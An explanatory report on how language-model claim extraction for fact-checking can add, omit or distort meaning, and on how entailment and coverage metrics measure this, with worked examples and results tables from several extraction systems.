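# Whether claims extracted by language models preserve the meaning of the source text

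## What claim extraction does and how it can change meaning

Claim extraction turns a text into a list of short statements, or claims, that a person or a program can handle one at a time. The source text may be an encyclopedia article, a news report or, most often in the research, a chatbot's long answer to a question. Usually a large language model receives a sentence, some instructions and a few worked examples, and returns the claims it finds. Researchers also use the terms subclaims, atomic facts and propositions to mean much the same thing.

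Claim extraction is mainly used for fact-checking. In the usual design, called decompose-then-verify, an extractor produces the claims, a verifier looks for outside evidence on each one and decides whether the evidence supports it, and a last step combines the verdicts into a score for the whole text. The verifier normally uses only the claim and the evidence, not the source text, so if the extractor drops a condition or adds a detail, the verifier checks the wrong statement and no later step catches the mistake.

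### Why split a text at all

The idea predates chatbots; Nenkova and Passonneau compared summaries by their "content units" in 2004. Most current systems derive from *FActScore*, a measure of factual accuracy that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied to biographies written by language models. They found an average of 4.4 pieces of information in each ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A checker who judges whole sentences can label a mixed sentence "partly supported", but annotators tend to disagree on that label. If the checker fails the sentence instead, a biography with two thirds of its facts right can get the same score of zero as one with a tenth right.

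Splitting avoids the choice. If $A_y$ is the list of claims extracted from a response $y$, and $C$ is a trusted body of text such as Wikipedia, the score is the share of claims that $C$ supports:

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives two practical benefits of splitting sentences into claims, besides partial credit. A checker can see which part of a sentence is wrong and can more easily find the passage relevant to that part.

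In the original study, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the list of facts, human annotators revised it, and a second group labelled each fact against Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated the procedure. They judged InstructGPT's unrevised lists close enough to the human-revised ones and put their remaining effort into the verifier. They stated their assumptions that support is beyond debate, that all facts weigh the same and that the knowledge source does not contradict itself. Wanner and colleagues observe that they also assumed, without stating it, that the list of claims is complete and faithful. The formula depends heavily on this assumption because the extractor determines both the terms of the sum and the number it is divided by.

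Several other systems follow the same general plan and differ mainly in how they extract:

- FActScore itself splits each sentence without looking at the sentences around it, and leaves pronouns as they are.
- SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, reuses FActScore's splitting prompt, rewrites each claim in a second step to replace vague references, and verifies with Google Search.
- VeriScore, the work of Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and uses neighbouring sentences to make them self-contained.
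- DnD, which Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, introduced, returns two matching lists from one prompt: bare claims, and the same claims with their context restored.
- Claim-Split, which Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, used to build a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources, asks GPT-3.5 to segment a sentence into individual facts.
- *RefChecker* (2024) extracts triplets (a subject, a relation and an object) where the others write sentences, and compares them with reference texts.

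The models in the early studies are long out of date, but the design is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster variant of VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main metric.

### One pipeline, stage by stage

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a system developed at Microsoft Research. Claimify is useful to follow closely mainly because it separates steps that other systems combine in a single prompt, which makes it easier to see where the meaning might change. It also did well in its developers' own comparison. Metropolitansky and Larson ran it with GPT-4o on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot.

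The first stage is sentence splitting. Claimify takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences with a standard tool, and joins any sentence of fewer than five characters to the next. It then attaches context to each sentence, by default the five sentences before it. The next stage also gets the five sentences after it. Splitting can leave a sentence ambiguous. For example, the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice to the reader or a report of what a company did. The line that introduces the list would show which, but in a long list that line may fall outside the five-sentence window.

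The next step is selection, in which the language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable, then discards it, trims it or passes it on unchanged. It discards advice to take public transport at one's destination. In a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds", up to 600 rotations per second, it removes "mind blowing" and keeps the figure. Claimify asks the model three times and discards the sentence unless the model finds verifiable content at least twice.

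Trimming a sentence changes the text, and it sometimes removes more than an adjective. According to one of the Copilot sentences, logging, mining, grazing and climate change threaten certain organisms, which "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts". Selection kept the threats and cut the forecast. This is defensible for fact-checking, because nobody can look up whether a forecast is true. But someone who reads only the claims gets a less alarming account than the author wrote.

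The third stage, disambiguation, deals with sentences that have more than one possible meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson look for two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity occurs when it is unclear what a word or phrase refers to. In "They will update the policy next year", for example, a reader may not know who "they" are, which policy is meant or which year. Structural ambiguity occurs when the grammar allows more than one reading. Their example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which might mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one.

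Under its instructions, the model must judge in such cases whether a group of readers, given the question and the context, would probably agree on one interpretation. If the context mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, they probably would, and Claimify rewrites the sentence to state that interpretation. If the context only calls both firms "environmental pioneers", they would not, so Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, not even the parts that are clear. Vague wording such as "some experts" does not count as ambiguity and can stay as it is.

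Structural ambiguity sometimes makes it unclear who is speaking. If a writer says that John emphasised the support he had received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship", the point about mentorship could be John's or the writer's. A harder example comes from a Copilot answer, in a sentence that began "According to CNN", praised solar power, and ended with the prediction that it could dominate the US grid within as little as ten years. The grammar leaves it unclear whether the prediction is CNN's or the chatbot's, and the context didn't give the year from which to count. Claimify rejected the sentence. An extractor without this stage would have had to choose a reading, and its list of claims would not show that it had done so.

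In the last stage, decomposition, the model writes a fully spelled-out version of the sentence, lists the separate propositions in it, and then adds whatever context a fact-checker would need if they saw only one proposition. It puts these additions in square brackets, which are useful because they show which words the model inferred. For example, if the question is about celebrities' stances on the Middle East, the sentence "John has called for peace" may become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

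The prompt for this stage also requires claims to keep attributions. If John highlights the importance of transparent communication, the claim must say that he does, not just that "transparent communication is important". The prompt's worked examples are a little looser than this rule. In one, California's senate "points out" that its bill recommends funding for schools, and the example answer says only that the bill recommends it. Leaving out the senate probably does no harm here, because "points out" implies that the statement is true. If the source said "argues" instead, the same cut would present the senate's opinion as fact.

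### Faithful and true are different things

A claim is faithful if it preserves what the writer of the source text asserted, whether or not the assertion is true. The verifier checks truth separately. Wanner and colleagues give the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A good extractor returns "Charles Babbage was French" and "Charles Babbage was a food critic" because the sentence asserts both, even though Babbage was English. If the extractor corrected his nationality, the list of claims would be more accurate, but the evaluation would be worse because the verifier could not detect the error.

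Conversely, "Charles Babbage was an engineer" is reasonable to believe about the real man, but an extractor that returns it has made a mistake because the sentence does not contain it. In a footnote, the same researchers compare a sentence about Allan Pinkerton, a detective in the United States, with one about Sherlock Holmes, a detective in London. The sentences don't show which man existed, and the extractor can process both equally well without that information.

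Researchers measure faithfulness under several names. Metropolitansky and Larson use three criteria, and the distinctions between them matter:

- Entailment concerns a single claim. The source text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source text is true. The entailment rate is the share of an extractor's claims that pass. Kamoi and colleagues call the same property correctness, and Wanner and colleagues call it coherence.
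- Coverage concerns the whole list: how much of the information in the source text the claims capture between them. Kamoi and colleagues ask for all of it, under the name completeness. Metropolitansky and Larson ask only for the verifiable part, and count it as a fault if an extractor explicitly includes the rest.
- Decontextualisation is the rewriting that lets a claim stand alone. In the usual definition a reader must be able to understand the claim without the source text, and it must still mean what it meant there.

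An extractor can satisfy any one of these criteria and fail the others. If it returned only one safe claim per page, it would have perfect entailment but very poor coverage. Copying the source text unchanged would give perfect coverage but no useful claims.

### One sentence, several ways to get it wrong

A constructed example makes the kinds of error easier to compare. Suppose the source text contains this sentence, in which systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading:

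> In a 12-week trial of 212 adults with mild hypertension, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg on average, the authors reported, but it had no effect in patients over 70.

| What the extractor returns | Kind | Relation to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "The authors reported that, in a 12-week trial of 212 adults with mild hypertension, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg on average." | Faithful claim | Must be true if the sentence is true |
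| "The trial was randomised." | Addition | The sentence gives no information on this |
| No claim about patients over 70 | Omission | Each claim may be faithful, but the list is incomplete |
| "The drug had no effect." | Distortion | Conflicts with the average fall of 4 mmHg |
| "The drug lowers blood pressure." | Over-generalisation | Right direction, but without the limits on who, how much and for how long |

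Many drug trials are randomised, so a model trained on thousands of trial reports could reasonably guess that this one was too. The guess may be correct, but it is still unfaithful to the source. Real additions are often more trivial. Wanner and colleagues show in their DnDScore paper that DnD produced the claim "the mid-1990s refers to the years around 1995" from a sentence about Liam Neeson's rise to fame. The claim is harmless and very likely true, but the biography did not contain it.

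Omission is a different kind of error because no individual claim is wrong, so a reviewer who checks each claim against the source will miss it. The reviewer would notice that the patients over 70 are missing only by checking the source sentence against the list. Without that exception, the claim in the first row, though faithful to the source, looks like good news for all 212 adults.

Mechanical edits can distort meaning, as in "The drug had no effect". The extractor cuts the sentence at "but", replaces "it" with "the drug" and drops the final phrase, yet every word of the result comes from the source. Systems that rely on grammar alone are prone to this kind of error. When Wanner and colleagues split sentences with PredPatt, a tool that works from a sentence's parse, it turned a statement about the mathematician John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a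 master's degree".

The over-generalisation is the easiest error to miss because it reads like a fair summary. It changes "lowered", which reports what happened once, to "lowers", which describes a standing property of the drug. It also changes systolic pressure to blood pressure and omits the 12 weeks, the mild hypertension, the average, the size of the effect and the age limit. The claim could therefore be false even if the sentence is true. The drug may do nothing for people with severe hypertension, or may stop working after six months, and according to the sentence itself it had no effect in patients over 70. The boundary between over-generalisation and distortion is not sharp, since both errors here come from lost qualifiers. In this report, "distortion" means a claim that misstates the finding, and "over-generalisation" means one that gets the finding roughly right but applies it too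 broadly. Other researchers, including Hu and colleagues (2024), have classified the errors differently.

Dropping "the authors reported" from the claim that the drug lowered pressure by 4 mmHg turns a reported result into an established one. Whether that matters depends on the use. A fact-checker who wants to know if the drug works may prefer the bare result, while someone recording what a document contains needs the attribution. It is also unclear whether "the authors reported" applies to the second half of the sentence. Most readers would assume that the authors also reported the lack of effect in older patients, but the grammar does not strictly require it. Claimify abandoned the CNN sentence because of the same ambiguity.

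### How small should a claim be?

Atomicity is the degree to which each claim holds only one piece of information. It makes errors easier to locate, but nobody can say exactly what counts as one piece of information. Metropolitansky and Larson take the claim "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides into one claim for each state. Each of those can be divided again. The California claim, for example, contains the claims that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has banned something, and that California exists. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, a benchmark for automatic fact-checkers, call the notion of "atomic" subjective and ambiguous. Their example is a chatbot's assertion that Canada is a constitutional monarchy "and as such, it does not have a king", which a checker could treat as one claim or as two. Two claims are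 easier to check, but splitting the assertion removes the "as such", so the checker no longer sees the chatbot's faulty inference that a constitutional monarchy has no king.

Bertrand Russell's account of atomic facts suggests where to stop splitting a sentence into claims. He held that an atomic fact consists of an individual having a property, or of a relation between individuals. Wanner and colleagues used this idea and a related theory of how sentences describe events to rewrite 21 example decompositions by hand, which they put in a prompt. The model then produced an average of 42.3 claims per biography that the source sentences supported, compared with 20.0 for the Claim-Split prompt on the same biographies. The number of facts extracted from a text can therefore depend largely on the examples in the prompt. Even the finer method left sentences far from fully split. Given a sentence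 about Alfred Hitchcock's death, no method they tried split the date into month, day and year, and none returned the simple claim that Hitchcock had died.

Splitting the text further would not obviously have helped. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted four claims from one description of Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. These claims overlap, so a single assertion counts several times in the score. Other sentences can't be split without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues cite the assertion that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement, whose meaning depends on the connection between its parts. VeriScore therefore aims to extract claims that each describe a single event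 or state "with all necessary modifiers". This is a sensible compromise, though the model must determine which modifiers are necessary.

Splitting text into small claims can also remove the context needed to check them. *DnDScore* argues that decomposition takes information out of a claim and decontextualisation puts it back. Its example is a biography that wrongly calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. Splitting yields "He was a director", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. Restoring the context yields "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", so the true claim that he was a director now fails because the decade is wrong. Decontextualising first does not solve the problem, because splitting then removes the context just added. RefChecker's triplets have a similar problem, and *RefChecker* lists their bias towards local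 context as a limitation.

Metropolitansky and Larson respond by leaving atomicity out of their evaluation, and cite earlier work in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking. Wanner and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, still favour small claims because they show exactly where an error is. Leaving atomicity out seems the better choice when the aim is to preserve meaning. The hypertension sentence can be split into "The trial lasted 12 weeks", "The trial had 212 participants", "The participants had mild hypertension" and "The drug lowered systolic pressure". The first three keep their meaning on their own, but people will act on the fourth, which no longer includes the details they need to judge how far to trust it. An extractor can put the duration, the number of patients and their condition back into that claim, but it is then no longer atomic,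 and a wrong number of patients would be enough to make it fail.

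## Checking that each claim follows from the source

The entailment test is like fact-checking, but it checks each claim against the source text instead of outside evidence. Researchers call the source text the premise and the claim the hypothesis.

An NLI model labels a claim "neutral" if the premise leaves it open, as with "The trial was randomised" in the blood pressure example, and "contradiction" if the premise conflicts with it, as with "The drug had no effect". Both count as failures in the entailment rate. If $A$ is the list of claims and $P_a$ is the premise for claim $a$, the rate is

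$$E=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{1}[P_a\text{ entails }a]$$

The formula doesn't specify how much text goes into $P_a$ or who or what decides whether that text entails the claim, and the result depends heavily on both choices.

### How an NLI model and an LLM judge decide

An NLI model is a fairly small classifier. It takes the premise and the claim together and returns a probability for each of three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), and the evaluator normally uses the most probable one. This is fast and takes little compute. But the model learned what counts as entailment from labelled examples, so a researcher can't make it stricter about hedges, for example, just by giving it instructions.

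A researcher who uses an LLM judge can write down the rules for it to follow. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) includes its judge's full instructions. The judge receives the source text, the question that prompted it (if there was one) and a single claim. It writes a short explanation, then a verdict, and names the type of error if the claim fails. Suppose the question is "What did Marie Curie discover?" and the answer is "She discovered radium." The judge should accept "Marie Curie discovered radium" because the question shows who "she" is. It should reject "Marie Curie discovered radium in 1898" because neither the question nor the answer gives the date, even though the date is correct.

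The rules on omissions are more debatable. Liu and colleagues tell the judge to overlook a missing date, place or instrument if the core assertion is unchanged, so "Alice played for Team B" passes when the source adds "in 2008". A claim that drops "if", "could" or "most" fails. If the source describes a car that "features" built-in GPS and anti-lock brakes, a claim that mentions only one of them passes. But if the source describes a water molecule that "is composed of" two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, a claim that leaves out the oxygen fails because it suggests that the molecule contains only hydrogen.

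Most of this agrees with the strict definition of entailment, but the rule on dates doesn't always. If Alice played for the team in 2008, she played for the team. But a statement of a country's population in 2026 doesn't entail the same figure without the year, and a judge following the rule could accept that claim. The entailment rate therefore depends partly on how the researchers worded their instructions.

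### Why the choice of premise matters

The premise can be the sentence the claim came from, that sentence with some context, or the whole document. Metropolitansky and Larson began with the sentence alone and a publicly available NLI model. One source sentence read "However, it was not implemented until 1998", and the claim was "The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998." The model labelled the pair neutral, which was correct for that premise, since the sentence doesn't show what "it" is or that Plankalkül is a programming language. The preceding sentence shows both, so the claim was faithful to the source, but the premise was too short to support it.

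They labelled 80 claims by hand, and the model's verdicts conflicted with theirs on 32. When they added the question and the preceding context to the premise, the conflicts fell to 12. But the longer premise often exceeded the model's limit of 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so they had to cut it short, and the model still did poorly on claims that drew on several parts of the context. They then switched to GPT-4o as an LLM judge, whose verdicts conflicted with theirs on five.

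A short premise penalizes extractors most when they do the most to make claims readable on their own. Replacing "it" with a name brings in information from another sentence, which a judge that sees only one sentence will treat as an addition. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore gave the judge the same context that each extractor had used: the entire answer for SAFE, the paragraph for DnD, and the three sentences before and the one after for VeriScore. This seems fair, though it means that claims from different systems were checked against premises of different lengths.

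Longer premises have a drawback too. If an extractor misreads one sentence and produces a claim that happens to match another, the claim passes when the premise is the whole document. But a long premise can also expose errors that a short one hides. Liu and colleagues use the whole source text and tell the judge to look anywhere in it for conditions and hedges. Suppose an article opens with "The drug lowers blood pressure" and explains two paragraphs later that this holds only for patients under 70. If the opening sentence is copied as a claim, it passes against its own sentence but should fail against the article. The whole document is probably the better premise for checking whether a claim preserves what the writer meant.

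### DecompScore: counting faithful claims

Wanner and colleagues used the shortest premise in 2024, when they proposed DecompScore. They took FActScore's automatic verifier, a version of Meta's LLaMA model, and gave it the original sentence in place of Wikipedia. DecompScore is the average number of claims per passage that the original sentences support. If $Y$ is the set of passages and $s_a$ is the sentence that claim $a$ came from,

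$$\text{DecompScore}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[s_a\text{ supports }a]$$

The score divides the sum by the number of passages, whereas the entailment rate divides by the number of claims. Every extra supported claim therefore raises the score, and an unsupported claim doesn't lower it. Wanner and colleagues ran several extraction methods on biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. The table shows four of the methods. Its last column averages percentages, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the two columns before it.

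| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims per biography (DecompScore) | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanner and colleagues' own prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% |
| PredPatt (based on grammar) | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% |
| Claim-Split, from WiCE | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% |

Claim-Split has the lowest DecompScore but the highest share of supported claims. It produces about 0.2 unsupported claims per biography, compared with 1.2 for Wanner and colleagues' own prompt. PredPatt produces 4.0, yet its DecompScore is nine points higher than Claim-Split's. The number of claims varies by a factor of two between these methods, while the share supported varies much less, so the DecompScore ranking mostly reflects how finely each method splits the text.

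Wanner and colleagues intended splitting to count toward the score, and they recommend inspecting the claims as well as the score. But the score counts a repeated claim the same as a new one. In their example about John Nash, many of the claims from FActScore's prompt restate an earlier claim with one more detail, and each restatement that the sentence supports adds a full point.

Wanner and colleagues also repeated the count with an NLI model, and the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.998. However, both counts depend mainly on how many claims a method produced, so they would correlate strongly even if the two judges disagreed about which claims were unsupported. The same NLI model's judgments later differed from Metropolitansky and Larson's on 32 of 80 claims. The model probably caused less trouble in 2024 because Wanner and colleagues' methods split sentences without restoring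 context, so a single sentence was usually enough to judge the result.

### Four extractors on the same answers

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors on the 396 Copilot answers, a dataset called BingCheck. GPT-4o ran all four extractors and also judged the claims. The last column of this table is the number of entailed claims divided by the number of answers, which is close to a DecompScore with a longer premise. That column does not come from their paper.

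| Extractor | Claims tested | Entailed | Entailed claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 19 |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 31 |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 56 |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 62 |

The two measures ranked the extractors in opposite orders. DnD produced the most entailed claims, but also about 3,000 that were not entailed, compared with about 60 for VeriScore. The difference between VeriScore and Claimify was not statistically significant, but all the other differences were.

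Failed claims most often contained outside knowledge or an invalid inference. One answer mentioned the Curiosity rover, and an extractor returned a claim about "NASA's Curiosity rover". The rover is NASA's, but the answer didn't mention NASA. Another answer described the Eiffel Tower as the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair and added that some critics disliked it. The extractor turned them into "critics present at the 1889 World's Fair", although they could have disliked the tower without attending. Metropolitansky and Larson found both errors by hand, after the judge had passed the claims.

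Part of the gap between the extractors probably comes from which sentences they attempted. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences. DnD and SAFE returned claims for more than 96%, because their prompts have no instructions for sentences without factual content. Claimify returned claims for 58% and VeriScore for 40%. An extractor that tries to get a fact out of advice is more likely to invent one than an extractor that skips the advice. A comparison limited to the sentences that all four attempted would show how much of DnD's lower rate comes from attempting sentences without factual content and how much from inaccurate rewriting.

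The published rates also slightly favor SAFE. Before the test, Metropolitansky and Larson removed fragments such as "Yashoda suggested the playfully", over 90% of which came from SAFE and DnD. Counting these fragments as failures would lower SAFE's rate by roughly two percentage points.

### Results from 2026

Liu and colleagues tested RefChecker, VeriScore and their own system, TriQua, with newer models. TriQua extracts triplets, as RefChecker does, but can attach qualifiers such as a date or a condition. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, extracted the claims. Qwen3.5 and another open-weight model, GLM-5, then judged them separately. The source texts were 157 ChatGPT biographies and 200 GPT-4 answers to LongFact questions, which cover subjects such as business, psychology and virology.

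The judges also checked decontextualisation. A claim fails this check if it contains an unclear reference, such as "he" or "the study", that the source text could have resolved. In each cell, the first figure is Qwen3.5's and the second is GLM-5's.

| System | Entailed, biographies | Entailed, LongFact | Decontextualised, biographies | Decontextualised, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 99.5% / 99.2% | 92.9% / 90.6% | 98.4% / 97.7% | 91.3% / 92.4% |
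| VeriScore | 99.6% / 99.1% | 97.0% / 95.7% | 99.2% / 98.5% | 98.0% / 96.8% |
| TriQua | 99.6% / 99.1% | 98.5% / 98.1% | 97.8% / 97.3% | 95.4% / 94.2% |

The three systems have almost the same entailment scores on the biographies, but RefChecker's score falls to between 91% and 93% on LongFact. Testing only on biographies would therefore suggest that the form of the claims hardly matters. Biographies consist largely of facts that fit easily into a triplet, such as where a person was born or which team they played for. LongFact answers contain more abstract statements with conditions attached.

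Liu and colleagues use the example of a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million as of 2026, "excluding overseas departments". RefChecker extracts a triplet with only the country and the figure, and puts the year and the exclusion in separate triplets. Anyone who reads the first triplet alone will take the figure to cover all of France.

VeriScore did best on decontextualisation but scored below TriQua on entailment in the LongFact answers. Liu and colleagues inspected its claims and found that it sometimes added context the source didn't contain. An extractor that adds more context to make claims stand alone has more chances to add something wrong. TriQua added less but left more references unresolved. TriQua's developers ran the comparison, and one judge was the model that had written the claims, but GLM-5 ranked the systems in the same order on LongFact.

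VeriScore's rate was 99.2% on the Copilot answers with GPT-4o, and between 95.7% and 97.0% on LongFact with a much newer model. These figures can't show what effect the model had, because the texts, the judges, the instructions and the length of the premise also changed. The text alone can change the rate substantially. In Wanner and colleagues' experiment, 98.7% of the claims extracted with one prompt were supported for biographies written by Alpaca 7B, compared with 88.9% for those by Vicuna 13B, both small language models from 2023. Some of the texts were refusals to write a biography, which adds noise to the comparison.

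The highest faithfulness rate, 99.8%, comes from a human check reported in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026). The team needed reliable claims to study how to detect errors in chatbot answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims, and two of the researchers compared 410 of them with the 15 source answers, which were biographies and short accounts of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. One claim misstated its source. Another 13 were correct but could not be understood alone, and three claims were missing.

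This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the claims were independent, one error in 410 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%, and claims from only 15 answers are not fully independent. The subjects were also mostly the kind that gives high rates elsewhere, with a single topic and many plain facts. The two readers were looking for factual errors relative to the answer. If they didn't count a missing "may" or "most" as an error, their standard was looser than Liu and colleagues' instructions.

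### From one claim to a whole document

A rate of 99% looks close to perfect, but people usually rely on the whole list of claims. If each claim is faithful with probability $r$ and the errors are independent, a list of $n$ claims contains at least one unfaithful claim with probability

$$1-r^n$$

Bouchard and colleagues extracted about 25 claims from a typical answer. If 99.0% of claims are faithful, as with Claimify, a list of 25 has about a 22% chance of containing at least one unfaithful claim. The chance is 58% at SAFE's rate of 96.6% and 94% at DnD's rate of 89.1%. For 95% of such lists to contain no unfaithful claims, about 99.8% of claims would have to be faithful. The manual check produced that rate, but 410 claims are too few to establish it with any confidence.

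The number of claims an extractor produces matters as much as its rate of unfaithful claims. On the Copilot answers, VeriScore averaged about 19 claims per answer and Claimify about 31. Although their rates are nearly the same, the formula gives a 14% chance that VeriScore's list contains at least one unfaithful claim and a 27% chance that Claimify's does. DnD averaged 70 claims per answer, of which seven or eight would be unfaithful, so almost every list would contain at least one.

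The independence of errors is only a rough assumption. If an extractor mistakes who "he" refers to, every claim from that sentence can be wrong. Such clustering leaves the average number of errors the same but concentrates them in fewer documents. With 25 claims per document and 99% of claims faithful, there is on average one unfaithful claim for every four documents. If the errors always came in groups of five, they would affect only 5% of documents instead of 22%, but each affected document would have at least five. The average number of unfaithful claims per document is therefore safer to report, since it doesn't depend on how the errors are grouped.

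### What passes the test

A claim can pass the entailment test and contain almost no information. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." An extractor could return "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", which follows from the sentence but omits both numbers a fact-checker would look up. Making a claim vaguer generally makes it more likely to pass. If the flag had 48 stars, the vague claim would still be true, so a verifier could mark it as supported and miss the error in the original sentence.

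The test also doesn't count claims the extractor never produced, so skipping difficult sentences can raise the rate. VeriScore had the highest rate on the Copilot answers, but it returned claims for far fewer sentences than the annotators found to contain facts.

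## Measuring what the claims leave out

The entailment test starts from a claim and looks for support in the source text. A coverage test goes the other way: it starts from a piece of information in the source text and looks for it among the claims. If $I$ is the list of pieces of information and $A$ is the list of claims,

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\mathbb{1}[A\text{ captures }i]$$

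The test has to use the whole list $A$ at once, because one claim can contain several pieces of information and one piece can be spread across several claims. The hard part is deciding what information the text contained ($I$), which has to be done before counting what is missing. Researchers take $I$ from the source text itself, from claims that people wrote for the same text, or from features that a program can find easily, such as names and numbers.

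LLM judges do badly when asked directly whether anything is missing, though this would be simpler than using the list. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes and transcripts of the consultations they record. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and checked whether the judge gave the flawed note the lower score, which would happen half the time by chance. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. An omission leaves no text for the judge to check. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete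 ones.

### Sentences and elements

Metropolitansky and Larson take the list from the source text and distinguish two levels of detail. Sentence-level coverage depends only on whether the extractor returned at least one claim for each sentence that contains a fact. Suppose one extractor is given the sentence about the iconic American flag and returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", while another returns one claim for the 50 stars and one for the 13 stripes. They get the same sentence-level score because both returned at least one claim for the sentence.

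Element-level coverage separates them. A language model breaks the sentence into elements, labels each one verifiable or unverifiable, and then decides whether the extracted claims capture it, either explicitly or by implication. Each element falls into one of these cells:

| | The claims capture it | The claims leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable element | True positive | False negative |
| Unverifiable element | False positive if explicit, true negative if only implied | True negative |

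The first extractor has one false positive ("iconic") and two false negatives (the numbers of stars and stripes). The second has two true positives and one true negative. Recall is the share of verifiable elements that the claims capture, which is the coverage formula with $I$ limited to verifiable elements. Precision is the share of captured elements that are verifiable, or true positives divided by all positives. It doesn't measure faithfulness, because the claim "The American flag is iconic" is faithful to the sentence but still lowers precision.

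The blood pressure sentence from earlier contains at least six elements:

1. The trial lasted 12 weeks.
2. It had 212 adult participants.
3. The participants had mild hypertension.
4. The drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg on average.
5. The authors reported this result.
6. The drug had no effect in patients over 70.

Suppose an extractor returns three claims: "The drug trial lasted 12 weeks", "The drug trial had 212 adult participants" and "The authors reported that the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg on average in the trial". The source text entails all three, so the entailment rate is 100%, and sentence-level coverage is also 100%. But the claims capture only four of the six elements, a recall of 67%. The two missing elements are the ones that limit who might benefit from the drug.

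That 67% depends on how finely the sentence is divided. If element 4 becomes three elements (the fall in pressure, its size, and the fact that it is an average), the same claims capture six elements out of eight, or 75%. The formula also gives every element the same weight, so leaving out the length of the trial lowers the score as much as leaving out the exception for older patients. Coverage scores are therefore best for comparing extractors on one fixed list of elements, which is how Metropolitansky and Larson used them.

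### What four extractors left out

The comparison used the same Copilot answers as the paper's entailment test. The last column of this table was calculated for this report from the paper's published rates, which imply that about 79% of the elements were verifiable.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Sentence-level recall | Share of all elements captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 98.6% | 56.1% | 67.8% | 45% |
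| Claimify | 96.7% | 87.6% | 93.9% | 72% |
| SAFE | 81.7% | 87.4% | 99.5% | 85% |
| DnD | 81.2% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 90% |

VeriScore had the highest entailment rate of the four, at 99.2%, but it left out 44% of the verifiable elements. Checking each of its claims against the source would turn up almost no errors and would not reveal these omissions.

Much of VeriScore's loss comes from skipping about a third of the sentences in which human annotators had found a factual claim. If the skipped sentences held as many verifiable elements as the others, VeriScore captured about 83% of the elements in the sentences it processed, compared with about 93% for Claimify and DnD. Better sentence selection would therefore help it more than better rewriting.

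DnD left out the least, but it also explicitly included about 80% of the unverifiable elements, compared with 3% for VeriScore. A fact-checker would waste searches on these elements, but they are useful to someone who wants a record of everything a document asserts. The last column is the better measure for that purpose, and there Claimify scores lower than SAFE, although their recall is almost the same.

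The test was somewhat easier than ordinary use. GPT-4o wrote the lists of elements and ran the extractors, so both depended on how the same model classifies content as verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson also kept only the 81% of sentences where the element labels matched the human annotators' judgments of whether there was anything to verify, which removed many borderline cases. They also excluded the sentences that Claimify had rejected as ambiguous. This favours Claimify, but only slightly, because judging by their counts it affected at most about a hundred of the 6,490 sentences.

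### Omissions by design

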